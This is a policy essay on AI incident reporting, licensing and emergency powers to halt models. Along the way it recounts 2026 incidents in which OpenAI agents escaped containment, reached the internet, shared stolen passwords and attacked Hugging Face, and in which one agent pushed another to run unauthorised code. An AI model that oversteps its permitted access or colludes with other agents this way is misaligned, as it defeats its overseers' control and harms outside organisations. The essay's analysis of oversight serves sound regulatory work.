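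Developers should write the first technical account, because they can do it fastest and know the most about the model. For a serious incident, an outside body should also examine what managers knew and what they did about it. Most importantly, the company should not choose the period that body examines or the questions it asks. An AI counterpart to America's National Transportation Safety Board could do this, but it would need the power to demand records. METR and Redwood had to accept OpenAI's limits because they were there by invitation.

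### Counting incidents from public posts

Information can also come from sources other than companies. CLTR's Loss of Control Observatory searches public posts for reports of AI systems slipping out of their users' control. It counted 158 cases in June 2026 and 306 in July.

The Observatory's method does not depend on a developer's willingness to report or on a legal definition, so it can pick up minor failures that no law requires anyone to report, such as an agent deleting files it was told to leave alone. It misses anything that users can't see. For example, nobody outside OpenAI could have posted about the message board in May.

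The count almost doubled in a month, but this does not mean that the number of events did. A case reaches the Observatory only if someone notices the behaviour, decides to post about it, and does so in a way that the search finds. The count is therefore roughly

events × share noticed × share posted × share found

If people used agents 25 percent more in July than in June, and those who noticed a problem were 55 percent more likely to post about it, the count would rise by a factor of 1.25 × 1.55, or about 1.94. That would account for the entire observed increase without any change in how the agents behaved.

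Publicity about the attack may have led people to post more in July. Hugging Face and OpenAI made their announcements on 16 and 21 July, and people who had ignored an odd result in June may have thought one worth posting a month later. Daily figures would help to test this, because publicity can't explain a rise that began before 16 July. The Observatory could also divide its count by a measure of agent use, and check a sample of posts for jokes, exaggerations and repeated reports of the same event. Without such checks, the posts are better for discovering new kinds of failure than for measuring a trend.

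### What happens after a report

An incident report is useful only if someone is ready to act on it. CLTR's report on British preparedness addressed this problem ten months before the Hugging Face attack. The Australian case is a small example of poor preparation. OpenAI has apologised for how it handled the breach and admitted that it should have shared early findings before finishing its own investigation. A government can also make such mistakes less likely by naming one office to take these reports at any hour and deciding in advance who warns the affected organisations and who investigates.

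The White House's new Super Intelligence Force responded to Anthropic's October disclosure by telling developers that they must report such incidents at once and promptly repair any damage. At its first formal meeting, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. As Fischer and Presta note, no federal law clearly requires companies to report breakouts. Companies that want good relations with the White House may comply anyway, but the demand doesn't define an incident precisely enough for them to know which ones to report.

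In mid-October, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published federal guidance that comes much closer to a workable definition. It defines a "super intelligence control incident" as a case in which an agent does something significant without instructions and so undermines its operator's measures for limiting the task or keeping humans in control. The incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. An event that made such an incident reasonably foreseeable or imminent counts as a near miss.

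Under this definition, an event can be an incident without causing a death or $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face attack clearly qualifies. The agents' escape to the internet in May also qualifies if it was "significant". The visa applications probably qualify too, because the model left its practice environment for a live government site.

The guidance excludes cases in which an adversary directs the agent, for example by hiding instructions in a document. This exclusion is harder to apply to the Hugging Face attack, because some agents acted on orders from other agents. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. Treating the second agent as an outside attacker would make little sense, since both belonged to OpenAI and neither had permission. The agencies could add a sentence saying that the exclusion does not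 cover such cases.

The agencies also say that after an incident a developer should preserve the evidence, keep logs that are hard to tamper with, reconstruct what the agents did, find the root cause and write a report on the lessons. The guidance creates channels for sharing information about incidents and near misses with the three agencies. Hoefer warns that candid reports would also be useful to prosecutors and plaintiffs, so developers may send the agencies short, carefully edited accounts, particularly while the practices are voluntary.

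California, New York and Illinois could adopt the federal definition and attach their own deadlines and penalties to it. The better definition would then have the force of law, and developers would have one test to apply across the country.

Under the guidance, developers should also strengthen their controls before the affected systems resume work. After the incident of 5 July, OpenAI's security team closed one route, removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the affected server, and the cybersecurity tests resumed. But these measures did not contain the agents, which by 8 July had rebuilt their message board and were back on the internet. Two days later they were sharing Hugging Face passwords. If OpenAI had promptly reported the incident on 5 July, officials would have known about the problem before the attack, but they would also have needed the power to stop the tests from resuming.

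## Licensing, approval and powers to stop a model

OpenAI did not need permission to resume its cybersecurity tests after the incident of 5 July 2026. Under a licensing rule, an activity is illegal until the state permits it, so OpenAI would have had to wait for an official's approval. A halting power would have let an official stop the tests, but OpenAI could have continued them until an official used that power.

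### Four powers and their defaults

Calls to "license AI" can refer to different laws. A company licence permits a developer to build or sell frontier models at all, much as a banking licence permits a firm to take deposits. Training approval permits one large training run, and release approval permits the developer to offer one finished model to others. A halting power lets officials suspend or restrict a model that a developer is already training or using.

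| Power | Who has to prove what | If the regulator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Company licence | The company shows that it is competent and secure | A new company cannot start; a licensed one carries on until its licence expires |
| Training approval | The developer shows that the planned run is safe enough, mostly from forecasts | The run does not start |
| Release approval | The developer shows that the finished model is safe enough, from tests and perhaps a safety case | The model stays unreleased |
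| Halting power | The regulator shows that the model is too dangerous | The model stays in use |

Agencies are often slow, so what a company may do while it waits can matter more than who bears the burden of proof. Lawmakers can set this default either way. In American drug law, a company may start testing a new drug on people 30 days after filing its plans unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objects, but it may not sell the drug until the agency approves it. OpenAI's plan for compulsory evaluations resembles the rule for drug trials, because a release could go ahead if CAISI did not respond. If silence meant refusal, delays would hurt developers and give them a good reason to lobby for a bigger agency. But a hostile official could also block a company by leaving its application unread.

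A regulator that licenses companies can revoke a company's licence, but this would stop all of the company's frontier work, so it is a poor response to a problem with one model. Anderljung and colleagues would consider measures this severe for a company that repeatedly released models useful to cybercriminals, ignored explicit instructions to stop and caused billions of dollars in damage.

### Why require permission in advance

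The case for licensing in the 2023 white paper begins with the problem that penalties come after a company has broken the rules, which may be too late to deter very large harms. Suppose a month's delay would cost a developer $500 million and lower the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster by a tenth of a percentage point. The delay would reduce society's expected losses by $1 billion. But a company worth $200 billion can't pay more than that in damages, so the delay would reduce its own expected losses by only $200 million. Its owners would do better to release the model on time, even if they were certain to lose every lawsuit after a disaster.

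This is a good argument against relying on lawsuits. Khan notes that OpenAI's plan depends on liability to enforce its other duties, yet states it as a single principle and leaves others to develop a workable standard. The argument is weaker as a case for licensing, because a regulator can also act before anyone is harmed by fining a developer that skips a required test. Requiring permission adds most when a developer has followed every rule and the model is still dangerous. There would then be no violation to fine, but a regulator with the power to approve releases could block the model.

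Anderljung and colleagues also argue that licensing only the release of a model may be inadequate, because thieves may steal it or staff may use it before release. Some developers may never sell the model but use it to produce inventions that they sell. They therefore suggest licensing development as well, which might require a developer to protect its models from theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before each new training run. The Hugging Face attack supports this part of their argument, since a release licence would not have covered the internal research model that was mainly responsible.

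Other dangerous industries, such as airlines, power stations, drug makers and banks, must already get the government's approval, report to it regularly and follow safety rules. The closest parallel to AI development is the US Federal Select Agent Program, which covers most people who hold certain dangerous germs and toxins. They must register, pass security checks, follow handling rules and accept inspections, even if they never sell anything. A thief can also multiply a small stolen sample of germs, much as they could copy a stolen model. But officials can't list dangerous models in advance, as they do with germs, because those models don't exist yet.

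### What has to be in place first

Anderljung and colleagues propose licences only for the riskiest activities, where evidence suggests that large-scale harm is possible and other approaches look inadequate. They thought licensing the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the danger. A licensing system would also need safety standards, tests of whether developers meet them, a technically informed way of updating both, and officials who understand frontier AI. Governments could subsidise smaller developers so that compliance costs did not keep them out.

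After the incidents of 2026, the condition about risk is much easier to meet than it was in 2023, but the condition about standards is still not met because auditors lack agreed criteria and tests are a poor way to show that a model is safe.

This mismatch is a difficulty for the original proposal, which implicitly relied on governments having time to develop standards before models became dangerous enough to need licences. It is a reason to prefer the powers that depend least on precise tests. An inspector can judge whether a company has secured its servers and fixed a known containment failure, and those are reasonable conditions for a company licence today. A judgement that a particular model is safe enough to release is much harder to defend.

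### Howard on concentrated power

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, gave feedback on the white paper and published a long reply, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argues that if AI becomes as powerful as supporters of licensing expect, the people with full access to it will have enormous power over everyone else. Licensing would reserve that access for a few large companies and parts of the state, and such power attracts people who want to abuse it. Howard also argues that a general-purpose model is more like a computer than a finished product, so its developer can't guarantee that nobody will misuse it. A regulator that demanded such a guarantee would in effect ban sharing models. He would regulate harmful uses and keep the technology open, so that society as a whole can learn to defend itself.

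Supporters can reply that power over frontier AI is already concentrated, because few organisations can afford the largest training runs. A licence can restrict what these organisations do with their models in private, which customers and competitors cannot do. This reply works only if the licence covers internal use. A law that controlled only releases would keep a powerful model from the public while its developer used it freely, which is very close to the outcome Howard fears.

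The objection also applies to governments. An official who can stop a model can threaten a company for political reasons. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, describes Anthropic as the target of a "capricious executive branch" and thinks this explains the company's wish to limit official powers. Written reasons, a narrow legal test and access to a court reduce the danger of abuse. They would not satisfy a critic who thinks no government should decide who may build powerful AI, but that critic also has to accept the release of models that no government can stop.

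### Narayanan and Kapoor on feasibility

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more practical argument in *Licensing Is Neither Feasible nor Effective for Addressing AI Risks* (2023). As training gets cheaper and knowledge spreads, many people will eventually be able to build a model that only a few companies can build now. Stopping them all would require extreme surveillance of computing. Licensing would also push customers towards a small number of approved models. If hospitals, banks and power companies all relied on the same model, one flaw could affect them all. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the effort into defences that work no matter who builds the model.

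A licence can still buy time. Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model that costs $70 million to train, and better methods alone cut that cost sixfold each year. Training an equivalent model would cost $1 million after

ln(70) / ln(6) ≈ 2.4 years.

If costs only halve each year, the delay is about six years. During that time, software companies could use the licensed models to find and fix their own weaknesses, and companies that make DNA to order could start screening for dangerous sequences. Anderljung and colleagues recommend such screening alongside regulation. But the delay is useless if nobody prepares, and it may be shorter than calculated, because someone can steal the model or distill a cheap copy of it and spread the capability much sooner.

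The reply is less convincing on dependence. The cost of getting a licence can limit the number of companies even if the rules do not, and subsidies would only partly offset this. Regulators would need to watch for shared weaknesses among approved models as well as danger from unapproved ones.

### Guha and colleagues on tools and goals

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), by Neel Guha and colleagues, examines disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. It argues that a rule can miss its purpose because the tool doesn't fit the harm or because its goals conflict. Lawmakers often want AI to be safe, fair, private, accurate and open, but no rule can fully deliver all of these at once. Guha and colleagues also doubt that governments have the technical methods and institutions to carry out many of the proposals.

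Licensing is especially open to this criticism because the consequences of getting it wrong are so serious. A licence for training very large models would do nothing about a small program that rejects job applicants because of their race. Discrimination laws already address that, and enforcing them better might help more than any AI licence. Requiring developers to keep their models' weights secret might make theft harder, but it would also prevent independent researchers from studying the models.

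Supporters can avoid much of the mismatch by giving a licence one narrow purpose, such as preventing mass casualties. The value conflict is harder to avoid. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill on frontier developers, treats catastrophic risk as acceptably mitigated when a model's expected benefits outweigh it. That requires weighing, for example, faster cancer research against a small chance of an epidemic. Under the version introduced in July, private assessors would make this judgement about the largest developers. They may be good at testing models, but that gives them no special authority to decide how many deaths a medical advance is worth risking. Congress could at least set the risk limit itself and leave assessors to judge whether a model stays below it.

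### What drug approval depends on

People who want AI models to require government approval often point to the FDA. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has studied the agency's history, and Carson Ezell examine the comparison in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They use the term "approval regulation" for a system in which a company must run certain experiments and may sell its product only if the government accepts the results. They conclude that simply copying drug approval would work badly for frontier AI, for four reasons.

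Drug approval depends on a clearly defined product. A pill has a fixed composition, and the factory must keep making it the same way. An AI developer can change a model's weights, instructions, filters or tools after testing, and a customer can connect it to new software. An AI regulator would have to decide which of these changes made the model a new product.

Drug trials also work only for harms that researchers can anticipate and measure. Researchers give a drug to some patients and not to others, then compare the results, and a trial with thousands of patients can reveal a fairly rare side effect. They have no comparable way to measure the chance that a model helps cause a pandemic, because they cannot run a pandemic as an experiment. Nobody may even have thought of some of the possible harms.

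A drug mostly harms the person who takes it, so doctors can notice a problem in the first patients and stop prescribing it before millions more take it. Harm from AI can spread to many people before the regulator understands the first case, for example through a stolen model or a newly discovered method of attack.

Finally, the FDA usually deals with one company that is responsible for a drug. With AI, by contrast, one company may train a model, another modify it, a third build it into an agent and a fourth give that agent access to bank accounts. The original developer can't test every combination, and the later companies may not know enough to test the model itself.

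These arguments are strong against treating release approval as a certificate of safety, but weaker against licensing companies based on their security and competence, which doesn't require the regulator to predict every harm. Carpenter and Ezell themselves leave open the possibility of approval later, once governments have learned from other kinds of regulation and researchers have improved the tests. But AI developers may invest too little in better tests until a release depends on the results. Drug companies run large, expensive trials mainly because they can't sell a drug without them.

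### The federal proposals of 2026

OpenAI openly advocated licensing in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, but attention in Washington later moved to published safety frameworks. A 2025 Senate bill would nonetheless bar advanced AI systems from the market until they met safety criteria in a Department of Energy programme, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The department would also have 360 days to recommend to Congress a permanent system, which could include licences, according to MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*.

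Several stronger proposals followed the AI incidents of summer 2026. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models but would override state AI laws. By December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious frontier bills, none of which would override stronger state laws. The table compares these three with the draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress.

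| Proposal | Who decides | On what evidence | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (emergency powers as introduced in July) | The Secretary of Commerce | A written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, or a preliminary one for a short order | Immediately on delivery to the developer |
| MONITOR Act | The government, through a new regulator in the Commerce Department | Assessments by independent verification organisations | The model waits for approval |
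| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | The Secretary of Commerce | Tests by government evaluators inside the company, measured against federal standards | Emergency orders almost as soon as it becomes law; most other powers after 18 months |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal court | A detailed case by the Commerce Department | Once the court rules |

MONITOR, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, is the only one of the four that Hashim and colleagues call a full licensing regime. They say it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If so, the choice is partly between formal and informal approval. A developer that depends on White House goodwill has no published standard to meet and no clear decision to challenge in court, so even companies that dislike licensing might prefer a statute.

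The SAFE AI Act comes closest to controlling training. Under it, CAISI could limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow or how much it puts into developing its models, and could require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. These limits would apply continuously, so a developer would not need approval for each run. This suits methods that improve models through many small steps, where it is hard to say which run to approve. But officials would first need a reliable measure of capability growth, and developers would have good reason to dispute it.

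The bill's 18-month wait is a serious weakness. If Congress passed it in March 2027, most requirements would start in September 2028, and a developer could release several generations of models by then. Giving the Secretary emergency powers early makes sense, but the Secretary would have to use them without the embedded evaluators who are meant to supply the evidence.

According to the Office of Rep. Lieu, a separate House proposal, the "kill switch" bill of July 2026, would give the shutdown power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, in consultation with the director of national intelligence and others. If Congress passed it along with one of the Commerce bills, two departments could give a developer conflicting orders. One department should have the final decision, and the other should be required to share what it knows.

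### Emergency orders and appeals

The July text of the FRONTIER Act is unusually detailed about the power to stop a model. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk much as California's law does, with the same thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion in damage. An order could be narrow, for example cutting off anonymous customers or forbidding the developer to connect the model to the internet until it had fixed a particular flaw.

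Suppose a developer discovers on 1 March that a model has repeatedly escaped its controls. The Secretary could issue a provisional order that day on a preliminary judgement. Unless there was no time, the developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem. The order would expire by 15 April. A final order, with written findings, could run for 90 more days, until mid-July, and the Secretary could renew it only with new findings based on the facts at that time. The Secretary could not issue another provisional order on the same facts.

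A developer could ask for an expedited hearing, and a court could suspend an order or set it aside. The developer could also ask the Secretary to lift the order, and the Secretary would have to answer within 14 days. The Secretary would have to tell Congress about each order within three days and publish final orders with some redactions. These protections make it hard to keep a model closed indefinitely without explaining why. They also create a tight schedule, because a final order can only replace a provisional order that is still in force. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to decide the case before the provisional order expired.

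The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a present or impending risk, which suggests that the danger must be present but disaster can be improbable. A developer might argue that "imminent" means the disaster itself has to be likely and close, but the first reading is more sensible. If stopping a model costs $100 million a day, a 45-day order costs $4.5 billion. Preventing a trillion-dollar disaster would justify that cost if the chance of disaster during those days was above 0.45 percent. If officials had to show that a disaster was likely, they would have to leave models running even when the risk was far above that threshold.

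On this reading, the Secretary might have been able to stop OpenAI's tests after 5 July 2026, when the company found that agents had got past its controls. Unlike California's law, the bill would also treat loss of control as a critical safety incident even if it caused no death or injury. But to stop the tests before the attack on Hugging Face, the Secretary would have had to show a material risk of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage when OpenAI's own managers had not yet understood how serious the problem was.

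Anthropic's draft bill would require the government to persuade a federal court before blocking a model, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The government could block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk on a similar scale from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours after finishing their assessment to tell the Commerce Department. The department would then have to go to court, where the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators.

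This protects companies well against a politically motivated official, but it is slow, and few judges know much about frontier AI. Hashim reports that Nathan Calvin of Encode also objects that the draft requires the court to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model in use. Anthropic has said it will revise the wording on state laws and has suggested that later proposals will deal with some of the other criticisms.

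A better arrangement would let the Secretary stop a model at once and require a judge to confirm the order within about two weeks. If the Secretary was wrong, the company would lose about two weeks of business, whereas under Anthropic's draft the public would bear the risk until the court ruled. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise both emergency authority and due process in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs. For MONITOR, the most important appeal is against a refusal. American courts can generally review an agency's final decisions, but a developer would have to keep the model off the market during the appeal.

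All the emergency powers in the July text apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The bill would let officials raise this threshold by regulation but not lower it. According to Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 were trained with less compute than that, so the threshold probably needs to be lower.

### A model with public weights

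A power to stop a model has little effect once the developer has published the weights. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would cover fine-tuned, compressed and merged versions of a model, but they would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. Someone who downloaded the weights and works independently would not be bound. An order could require the developer to take down its own copy, and might lead a hosting site to do the same, but thousands of other copies would remain.

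When a developer plans to publish a model's weights, release approval is the last power that can fully prevent the harm. The regulator would have to judge the most dangerous version that users could produce, since anyone could remove the safeguards. It could approve the model in stages, first for use on the developer's servers and later, in a separate decision, for release of the weights. The first stage would reveal some problems while the developer could still withdraw the model. Under the July version of FRONTIER, publishing the weights counts as a substantial modification, which requires a new public disclosure but not permission.

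The bill deals sensibly with the common defence that an open release gives away nothing new. A developer could argue this if the same information is available in a textbook, but not if the only other source is another company's model. Without that restriction, developers could use one reckless release to justify every later one.

A regulator could address public weights earlier by requiring developers, as a condition of a company licence or training approval, to get further permission before publishing them. The condition would bind only domestic companies, because an American regulator has no comparable power over a foreign developer that publishes its weights abroad, and users could easily evade a block on downloads. The objection that licensing is infeasible is therefore strongest for open models, and defences against misuse matter most for those models.

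### A model that its developer never releases

MONITOR's requirement for approval before release would not apply to a model kept inside the company, so the developer could still use it for its own research, including research on the next model. The SAFE AI Act would cover this case better, because government evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release. A company licence or training approval would also cover it, provided that the model met the compute threshold.

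The halting power in FRONTIER's July text covers development and internal use, but the Secretary has to know about the danger first. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years would have to undergo the assessments that can lead to an emergency order. A laboratory with $20 billion from investors and no revenue would be exempt from these assessments and from the bill's ordinary compliance audits, which apply above $50 million in revenue. The Secretary could order it to stop using a model above 10^26 operations, but would probably learn of the danger only from a whistleblower or an incident report. Congress could close this gap by basing the duty to undergo assessments on AI spending alone.
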